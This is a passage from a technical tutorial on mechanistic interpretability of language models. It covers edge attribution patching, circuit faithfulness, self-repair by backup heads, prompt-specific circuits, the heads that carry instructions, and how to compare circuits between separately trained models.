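Patching every head in GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs per prompt. The number of connections between components is much larger, from about ten thousand in GPT-2 Small to about a million in Llama 3.1 8B, so patching each of them is often impractical. Gradient methods estimate all the effects at once. If $M$ is the metric and $a_e$ is the activation on connection $e$, edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the score

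$$\big(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{changed}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}.$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the rate at which the metric responds to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. The estimate is good only if the rate stays roughly constant between the two prompts, and it often doesn't. For instance, an attention weight that is already close to 1 barely responds to a small change in its inputs, although a large change would matter.

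EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher improve on this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved at that stage. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 3. Its contribution is 9 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 12, which is the score the weighted method gives. Multiplying the total rise of 10 by the first gradient gives 10, and multiplying it by the average gradient gives 20. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the weighted method's circuits changed as much as EAP-IG's or less when the researchers drew a new sample of prompts.

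These methods are fast, so they are suitable for a first search. Claims about particular heads should still be based on actual patching or ablation, because the scores are estimates.

### Testing the circuit on its own

Faithfulness has the same form as recovery, but with a whole circuit in place of one component. One runs the clean prompt and replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value from the changed prompt. If $m(C)$ is the resulting logit difference, $m(G)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that of a model with everything replaced, then

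$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

With the earlier numbers, a circuit that produces a logit difference of 3.4 on its own has a faithfulness of (3.4 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.9. Like the share of a gap closed, this value is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which happens here when the change barely affects the full model's output. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt in a template. Most of these circuits came close to the ideal value of 1 on their own prompts, but one was off by about 20. Wu and colleagues attribute such extremes mainly to the division, not to missing connections.

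Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure without the baseline. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The MLPs remained active during this test. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is disabled, so the 26 heads don't fully explain the behaviour.

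A faithful circuit can still leave out heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether both lost the same amount. Removing random heads or whole classes gave similar results in both. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

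### Heads that take over when others are removed

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had largely replaced them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different set-up, and the logit difference changed by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. When they removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

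Ablating heads one at a time therefore misleads in two ways. The name movers look dispensable because the backups compensate for them, and the backups look irrelevant because the name movers are still there. Gong and colleagues measured the second error by ranking all the other heads and checking how often a known backup head ranked above a head that isn't one. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the backup ranked higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they ranked heads by how much their effect grew once the name movers were gone, the backup ranked higher 94% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

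Compensation by other heads could produce a false difference between models A and B. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in both models, but when it is removed, other heads make up 1.6 of the drop in A and none of it in B. Ablation then gives an effect of 0.4 in A and 2.0 in B, as if B relied on the head five times as much, although the head contributes the same amount in both during normal operation.

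Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and that Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation across several model families and sizes on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales what remains after a head is removed.

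McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting "Mary". The backup heads, by contrast, promote the name they attend to, but they attend to it less while the name movers are active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that compensation in general is a counterweight that is already active in the intact model. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal from the opposite prompt) and measured a later unit's contribution to the answer, which followed a straight line:

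$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, for example, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is neutral. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, but it looks like a backup that has switched on. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 units had such a slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The evidence covers only signals within the normal range, and the researchers selected the 81 units for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, so it doesn't establish that all compensation works this way.

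Their argument also affects how to interpret ablations. Zero and mean ablation correspond to different values of $\lambda$ on different prompts. The values presumably differ between models too, in which case the same ablation could disturb model A more than model B.

### Several circuits for one task

Researchers usually trace a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption and found that it often fails.

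They compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them in common, score 60/140, or 0.43.

Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The model has to prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". The prompts came from several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia 160M and in two other tasks, including the indirect-object task. In one case, the researchers patched in a circuit found on another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the patch encouraged singular ones instead.

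Models differ in which features of a prompt change their circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced indirect-object circuits prompt by prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, varying the order of the names and the wording. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by whether the indirect object came before or after the subject, regardless of wording. Pythia 160M's circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording. Anyone who compared the two models on a single template would have missed this difference, or mistaken one model's response to that template for its general mechanism.

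Different circuits can still use the same heads. In GPT-2 Small, name mover 9.9 is active with both name orders but receives different signals. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label as the second item in a parallel pair. When it comes first, that signal is unavailable, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a label that passed a statistical check. The descriptions are therefore tentative, but the finding that the signals differ doesn't depend on them.

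Low overlap alone doesn't show that a circuit fails on other prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly by taking the circuit from one variant of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and counted a failure only when the loss exceeded the noise:

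| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The losses could be large. When the prompt listed the contents of several boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When a circuit transfers between two variants in only one direction, one mechanism may be more general and include the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. Completing a repeated sequence, the task induction heads perform, was the most stable, although it had only three variants.

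The overlap between circuits barely predicted these results. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. A circuit's faithfulness on the other variant is therefore worth testing, as well as counting shared connections.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of prompt, the same search returned a single circuit of the same size that combined parts of both, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit from a varied set of prompts may be a similar mixture, and its makeup would then depend on how many prompts of each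 kind the set contains.

### Components shared between tasks

In apparent contrast, Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that models reuse mostly the same components across a task's prompts. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, the indirect-object task and two sets of science questions. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of heads and MLP layers with the highest EAP-IG scores, and a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. In the median case, components in the task's circuit made up 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit.

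The results contrast partly because Li and Subramani counted heads and whole MLP layers, while Wu and colleagues counted connections, and the same components can pass information along different connections. Another reason is that much of what recurs isn't specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP layers and three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of those heads attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

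Individual MLP neurons vary more across a task's prompts than whole components do, but they are more specific to the task. The neurons in a task's circuit covered only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit, but removing them harmed that task by 29.4 points more than removing other tasks' neurons did.

This makes shared heads weak evidence of a shared algorithm. According to Li and Subramani, earlier researchers found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, identifying the indirect object and naming the colour of an object, shared 78% of their heads, and took this as a sign that the model solves both in a similar way. But the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap heavily, and those tasks have little in common. If removing a head makes model A stop answering in French, one should check whether A can still do arithmetic without it.

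The choice of search method can affect the circuit found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task and model, the circuits it found had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 with those from EAP-IG, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

### Measuring variation within a model first

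Before reading a difference between two models' circuits as meaningful, we need to know how much the circuit varies within each model. Suppose A and B come from the same base model, so that their heads correspond, and the researcher traces a circuit for "Answer in French" in both. The Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.48, which seems to show that the models follow the instruction in different ways. The researcher then traces A's circuit again with "Reply in French" and "Use French for your answer", and does the same in B. The table shows two possible results:

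| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A with different phrasings | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B with different phrasings | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| A and B with the same phrasing | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In case 1, the circuits vary as much within each model as between the two, so the low overlap is not evidence that the models differ. In case 2, the circuits differ much more between the models than within each one, so the difference is worth investigating. New samples of prompts with the same phrasing provide a second baseline, because the circuit can change when only the sample does.

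The comparison is fair only if the search method, circuit size, changed prompts and kind of ablation are the same for both models. Overlap is a poor guide to function, so the comparison should also include faithfulness. If A's circuit for one phrasing already fails on another phrasing in A, its failure in B proves little. Exchanging activations between the models later requires the same within-model baseline.

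The baseline can change during training. Li and Subramani found that the reuse of components across prompts in OLMo 2 1B was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires measuring the variation at both.

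## Which heads carry an instruction

Instructions usually require output that the prompt doesn't contain, so a head that copies tokens from the text can't produce it. For example, if the instruction "Answer in French" is followed by a question in English about the colour of the sky, the word "bleu" appears nowhere in the prompt. Some component has to represent the task at the position where the answer begins, and another has to use that representation to find the right word.

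### Heads whose output names the task

Function-vector heads represent tasks, but instructions and examples activate mostly different ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that represent a task in the same way under both kinds of prompt. They treated each head's output at the last position as if it were the final residual stream and projected it onto the vocabulary:

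$$W_U\, W_O^h\, r^h.$$

This gives one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens show which words the output resembles. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the top tokens for head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct include "cities", "towns" and a Chinese word for city. The list is nearly the same for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". For "The company that produces Mini E is", the same head's top tokens include "companies" and "firms".

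For each task, the researchers wrote a list of words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head is a lexical task head if its top ten tokens include at least one listed word on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. A retrieval head meets the same condition with the correct answer in place of the listed words.

These thresholds are low, but a head would rarely meet them by chance. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a list of 20 words, ten random tokens would include a listed word less than 0.2% of the time. Using lists written by three other language models identified similar heads. A more serious objection is that "The French translation of…" already contains the word "French", so a head that merely copied it would qualify. Prompts made of examples are a better test because they usually don't name the task.

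The study tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 tasks, including translating a word into French, giving its plural, naming the next item in a sequence and recalling a country's currency. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instruction prompts and example prompts shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads on average, counting only prompts the model answered correctly. These heads were largely different from the model's 20 strongest function-vector heads.

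Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads affect the answer by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, so that the average would represent the task but no particular answer. They multiplied each average by a constant and patched it into prompts such as "Japan:", which specify no task and which the model had answered wrongly. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't work nearly as well, even though related tasks share many of these heads.

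One experiment tests something similar to the instruction to answer in French. On JavaScript problems, a moderate boost to the heads that project onto "Python" made the model switch to Python 90% of the time. A small boost changed nothing, and a very large one made the model repeat the word "Python". In the paper's example, the Python code is inside JavaScript comments, so the switch was not always complete.

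The low end of the range, 10%, means that these heads explain little for some tasks. The search also can't find heads that represent a task in a form unlike any word. The tasks all have simple names, so it is unclear whether an instruction such as "be concise but mention any exceptions" has heads of this kind.

Base models also have lexical task heads. They are mostly the same heads as in the instruct versions and have comparable effects, so post-training seems to build on a mechanism from pretraining. Base models have fewer of these heads for most tasks, which may be partly due to the 10% threshold.

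### Why rewording a prompt changes the answer

Llama 3.1 8B can be four times as accurate at giving antonyms for the same words under one prompt as under another, depending on the wording and the number of examples. Yang and colleagues propose that equivalent prompts activate the same task heads to different degrees. When the task signal is weak, the retrieval heads extract other facts about the subject instead of the requested one. The model may have stored the fact that Dodge made the Bluesmobile but, when asked for the maker, output the film in which the car appeared.

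Correct answers were associated with more active task heads and larger outputs from those heads. Adding examples to the prompt had a similar effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number or strength of active task heads rose with accuracy. These are correlations, and an obscure question could both weaken the task signal and make the model less likely to answer correctly.

The researchers therefore took failed prompts and replaced the task heads' outputs with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. The model then answered some of them correctly. As the scaling factor increased, more retrieval heads projected onto the correct answer, and each added more to its logit. Since the patch changed only the task heads, this shows that the task heads influence the retrieval heads. It doesn't show how many of the original failures were due to a weak task signal, because scaling can make the task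 heads' outputs stronger than they are on successful prompts.

A prompt can also activate the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for naming a producer and strengthened those for naming a country.

The researchers also tested this on lists of numbers. After [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model chose the even number from a new list 94% of the time. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, it never did. The second pair of examples fits "choose the first number" equally well, so the 0% reflects a different interpretation of the task, and scoring it as failure is a little unfair. But a user might experience a failed instruction in the same way, with the model competently performing the wrong task.

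### When the answer format changes the verdict

The task can also stay the same while the required form of the answer changes. Developers often use language models to judge other models' outputs, and the verdict can depend on whether the prompt asks for a rating or a yes-or-no answer. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

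They studied five instruct models on five judging tasks: grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, helpfulness of a response and positivity of a review. For each task they traced one circuit for ratings and one for classification, using a version of edge attribution patching that also scores connections between token positions. They call the components that both circuits share the "latent evaluator" and the rest "task formatters".

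In Gemma 3 12B, the rating circuits of any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Changing the format had a large effect on which heads were involved. Of the 17 heads analysed on the grammar task, three belonged to both formats, nine only to ratings and five only to classification. In three of the five models, the shared part that the researchers later removed contained MLP layers but no attention heads, so comparing only heads would have missed it.

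Small circuits were usually enough to reproduce the ratings. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating difference between a good text and a bad one. Gradually removing the latent evaluator's connections made judgement collapse in the models tested.

To check that the models didn't need the latent evaluator for every task, Feldhus and colleagues removed its components and tested the models on factual questions. In four models, this nearly always did less damage than removing an equal number of random components. This is a weak test, because the damage can still be large. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on medical questions fell from 78% to 48%, compared with 20% after random removals. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the latent evaluator did more damage than random removals, lowering the score from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals.

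The main causal test was a transfer between formats. The researchers recorded the latent evaluator's activations on a prompt that called for the top rating and inserted them into a classification prompt that called for a negative answer. If these components carry the judgement in a form that both formats can use, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often it did, with an asterisk where there were 26 pairs or fewer:

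| | Grammar | Consistency | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | not reported | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgement is stable and that the format-specific output stage causes the inconsistency. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B fit this well. But the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only seven of the 24 reported combinations. The researchers mostly attribute the failures to the output stage too, though they acknowledge that a failure could also mean the activations themselves depend on the format.

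Another of their experiments points towards that alternative. They calculated the average difference between activations on good and bad texts and added twice this difference to the activations during new judgements. A direction from grammar ratings worked on a different task in the same format, raising Qwen 2.5 7B's average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. A direction from yes-or-no judgements of similarity did not raise the model's similarity ratings, which fell from 2.86 to 2.08, even though only the format had changed. These results are hard to reconcile with a judgement that is independent of format, unless the output stage blocks it.

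### Examples strengthen a circuit that already exists

Abstract rules allow a cleaner separation between representing a task and carrying it out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses three-token sequences in which the first two tokens are unrelated and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). After several examples, the model receives two new tokens and must supply the third. The answer is in the prompt this time, but copying alone still isn't enough, because the rule determines which of the two tokens to copy.

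Yang, Campbell and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied lexical task heads, had described a circuit for this in 2025. Symbolic abstraction heads convert the tokens into variables such as A and B, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads turn the predicted variable back into a token. (These retrieval heads find a token in the prompt, whereas the ones described earlier recall knowledge.)

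On the ABA rule, Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. The heads with the largest causal effect stayed mostly the same as examples were added, while the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen 3 4B, the ranking of the leading heads was less stable.

Wessel then took head outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. These are the accuracies for Gemma on the ABA rule:

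| Patched heads | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Symbolic induction | 31.0% | 70.5% |
| Retrieval | 17.5% | 67.0% |
| All available stages | 56.0% | 87.5% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 9.0% |

The two prompts contained the same final tokens, so patching the retrieval heads may have partly inserted the answer itself. A control avoided this problem by taking the symbolic induction heads' outputs from prompts with unrelated tokens. With one example, patching in these outputs still raised accuracy to 54%, and the gain was about two thirds of that with matching tokens. Those heads therefore carry information about the rule that doesn't depend on particular tokens.

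Adding a function vector for the rule at 25 times its ordinary size raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Removing the retrieval heads reduced this to 13%, while removing the symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65%. A model can therefore represent the rule strongly and still fail because the components that use this representation are missing.

With one example, Llama's accuracy on the ABA rule was 43 points higher than Gemma's. The gap fell to 7 points when each model received activations from its own ten-example prompts. This suggests that one example activates Gemma's circuit more weakly than Llama's, although both models were then close to maximum accuracy, which left little room for a gap. The workshop paper covers a narrow kind of rule, and Wessel did not repeat the patching on the more varied letter puzzles that showed the same growth in head effects.

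### Instructions and other text compete for attention

Heads can represent an instruction only if they receive it, and the rest of the prompt competes with it for their attention. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the instruction gets more. In every head and layer, they added a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. If $z_{t,s}$ is the original score between positions $t$ and $s$, the new score is

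$$z'_{t,s} = \begin{cases} z_{t,s} + B & \text{if } s \text{ is part of the instruction} \\ z_{t,s} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This multiplies the weight of each instruction token relative to any other token by $e^B$. If the instruction had a share $p$ of a head's attention before, its new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}.$$

For example, if a head originally gives 10% of its attention to the instruction, that share rises to 36% when $e^B$ is 5 and 69% when $e^B$ is 20. Everything else loses attention, including words in the question that the model may need to answer it. A word that had 30% drops to 21% when $e^B$ is 5 and 10% when $e^B$ is 20.

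Guardieiro and colleagues also derive how much harder it becomes for other text to override the instruction. They model a layer as a set of if–then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the text, with attention concentrated on the rules that currently apply. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, the influence that the competing text needs grows by a factor of about

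$$\frac{m\,e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and $e^B = 5$, the factor is 1.4. In a small model trained on logic problems, misleading text had to repeat more often to cause failures when $B$ was larger. Real attention heads don't apply discrete rules, so the formula is only a rough guide to chat models.

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct behaved as intended on four groups of tasks. SpotLight is an earlier method that gives the instruction a minimum share of attention:

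| | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0% | 4.3% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Instruction | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Instruction with constant boost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Instruction with SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% | 58.0% |

The boost clearly helps with instructions to express an emotion. It helps less with personas, where the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The other two groups show no benefit, so lack of attention to the instruction was apparently not what limited the model in those two groups.

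SpotLight does best on emotions, but the relevance of replies falls steeply as the minimum share of attention rises. With an instruction to sound sad and a minimum of 40%, the model responded to "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and never defined art. With the constant boost, a reply at $e^B = 19$ was still about art. A model can comply more often but reply worse in other ways, so comparisons between models should also score whether the reply answers the question.

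### What could differ between models A and B

These studies mostly compared prompts or interventions within one model. Applying them to a difference between two models is an inference, but they suggest three hypotheses for why B answers in French less often than A:

- **Weak representation:** B receives the instruction, but its task heads represent French more weakly.
- **Poor use:** B represents French as strongly as A, but its later components do less with it.
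- **Competition:** the English question draws attention away from the instruction more in B than in A.

Telling them apart requires a measure of the task signal that is comparable between models. If the models share a vocabulary, one can project the outputs of each model's lexical task heads onto it and measure how much they favour "French" over "English" where the answer begins. This measure is in logits, provided that the calculation includes the final normalisation. The size of the heads' outputs is not comparable, because separately trained models can have residual streams on different scales.

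One would record this signal with a very short question and with a long one. Then one would increase it by the same amount in both models and see how much the logit difference between "bleu" and "blue" changes. In their pure forms, the hypotheses predict different results:

| | Signal with a short question | Signal with a long question | Effect of the same increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak representation | Lower in B | Lower in B | Similar |
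| Poor use | Similar | Similar | Smaller in B |
| Competition | Similar | Lower in B | Similar |

If the signal is lower in B even with a short question, the attention patterns are worth checking too, since even a few English words might draw enough attention away from the instruction to weaken the signal. Attention from the final position alone can mislead, because tokens in the question may have picked up the instruction in earlier layers, and the final position can then read it from them. A better test is to boost attention to the instruction throughout B until its share matches that in A. If competition for attention is the cause, the French signal should recover. If the signal stays low, a weak representation of the instruction is more likely.

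A low signal could also mean that B represents French in a form that doesn't project onto words. To check this, one could take groups of heads outside the lexical task heads, average their outputs over prompts that B answered in French, and patch these averages into prompts that it answered in English. If one of these groups restores French at its ordinary strength, and random groups of the same size don't, the vocabulary projection has missed part of B's task representation.

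## Comparing circuits between separately trained models

Suppose models A and B come from different companies, and a head in A represents the instruction "Answer in French". Inspecting the head with the same number in B would be pointless, because head numbers don't match up between separately trained models. Anyone comparing the two models' circuits first has to decide which parts of B correspond to which parts of A, and in what sense.

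### Finding corresponding heads

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output. Equivalent heads can therefore have different numbers even in two models with the same architecture and training data.

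Layers have an order, but models differ in how many layers they have and how many heads are in each. Tokenisers can also split the same prompt differently. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) located the start of the second number in "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" at position 9 in Qwen 2.5 7B and position 7 in Llama 3 8B, apparently because Llama's tokeniser splits each number into two tokens and Qwen's splits it into four. The two models' attention patterns on this prompt therefore differ in size.

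Retraining one model is enough to leave many heads without a close counterpart. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They trained each configuration 50 times from different random starting weights, or five times for the 12-layer models. They then matched heads by where they attend. Let $\bar{s}(i, j)$ be the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of head $i$ in one copy and head $j$ in another, averaged over the same prompts. With $N$ copies in total, the stability of head $i$ is

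$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{j \in n} \bar{s}(i, j),$$

where $n$ runs over the other copies and $j$ over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. A head whose best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a stability of 0.7.

In a model with eight layers, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Searching all layers for a match raised the scores only slightly. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads considerably more stable. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads were more important to the model than their neighbours were.

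The measure does not include what a head writes, so two heads could match perfectly and still have different OV circuits. It is useful, though, for establishing a baseline, which is how much two retrained copies of A would differ. If A and B differ no more than that, the difference probably has little to do with why they answer differently.

### Three levels of comparison

Claims that two models share a circuit can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test:

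| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | Both models have heads that do the same thing | Score every head in both models with the same procedure |
| Role in the circuit | These heads receive the same kind of information and act on the same kinds of later heads | Trace the connections in both models with path patching |
| Algorithm | Both models compute the same intermediate results in the same order | Change one intermediate result in each model and check that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts |

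Induction heads pass the first test easily. For example, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports an induction score of 0.94 for the strongest of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B.

Attention heads that follow a similar rule in two model families can have opposite effects on the answer. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads make the correct name less likely. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that these heads help in the Pythia models, because they mainly make the wrong name less likely, which appears twice in the prompt.

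Trott proposes comparing components by function, time of development, position, relations to other components and location in weight space. He reads earlier work as showing that induction heads correspond across models in the first four respects. In his workshop paper, he also tracked previous-token heads through the training of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The heads emerged at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. The training step alone explained 95% of the variance in how much attention the strongest such head gave to the previous token. The head's layer was much less consistent. Trott measured only attention, so his results show that the models develop heads with similar attention patterns, but not what those heads do with the information.

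### What persists over training and scale

Tigges and colleagues tested all three levels most thoroughly, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They traced the circuits for four tasks at checkpoints throughout 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and completing the year a war ended so that it is later than the year it began. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

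Models of every size used much the same kinds of heads. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the model learned the indirect-object task. But individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 11.0 replaced head 5.9 as the main successor head (one that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday").

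To find out whether the algorithm survived such changes, they worked out the steps of the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and tested the same steps at earlier checkpoints. They counted a head as part of a step only if it passed a test for its kind and ablating it hurt performance. For each step, they then calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in this step}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could influence the next step}}.$$

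If ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 through the name movers, and ablating all earlier heads lowers it by 2.0 through them, the S-inhibition heads account for 60% of the effect. The measured percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. They stayed stable after the circuit formed, even as its heads changed. The same steps also mattered in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

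At a value of 50%, heads outside the description account for half of the effect, so a second mechanism could change without affecting these numbers. Larger models also had circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A difference in circuit size between A and B may therefore reflect only their difference in model size. The Pythia models share their training data and most of their design, so they are a favourable case for this comparison. Tigges and colleagues add that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

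### Similar activations at similar depths

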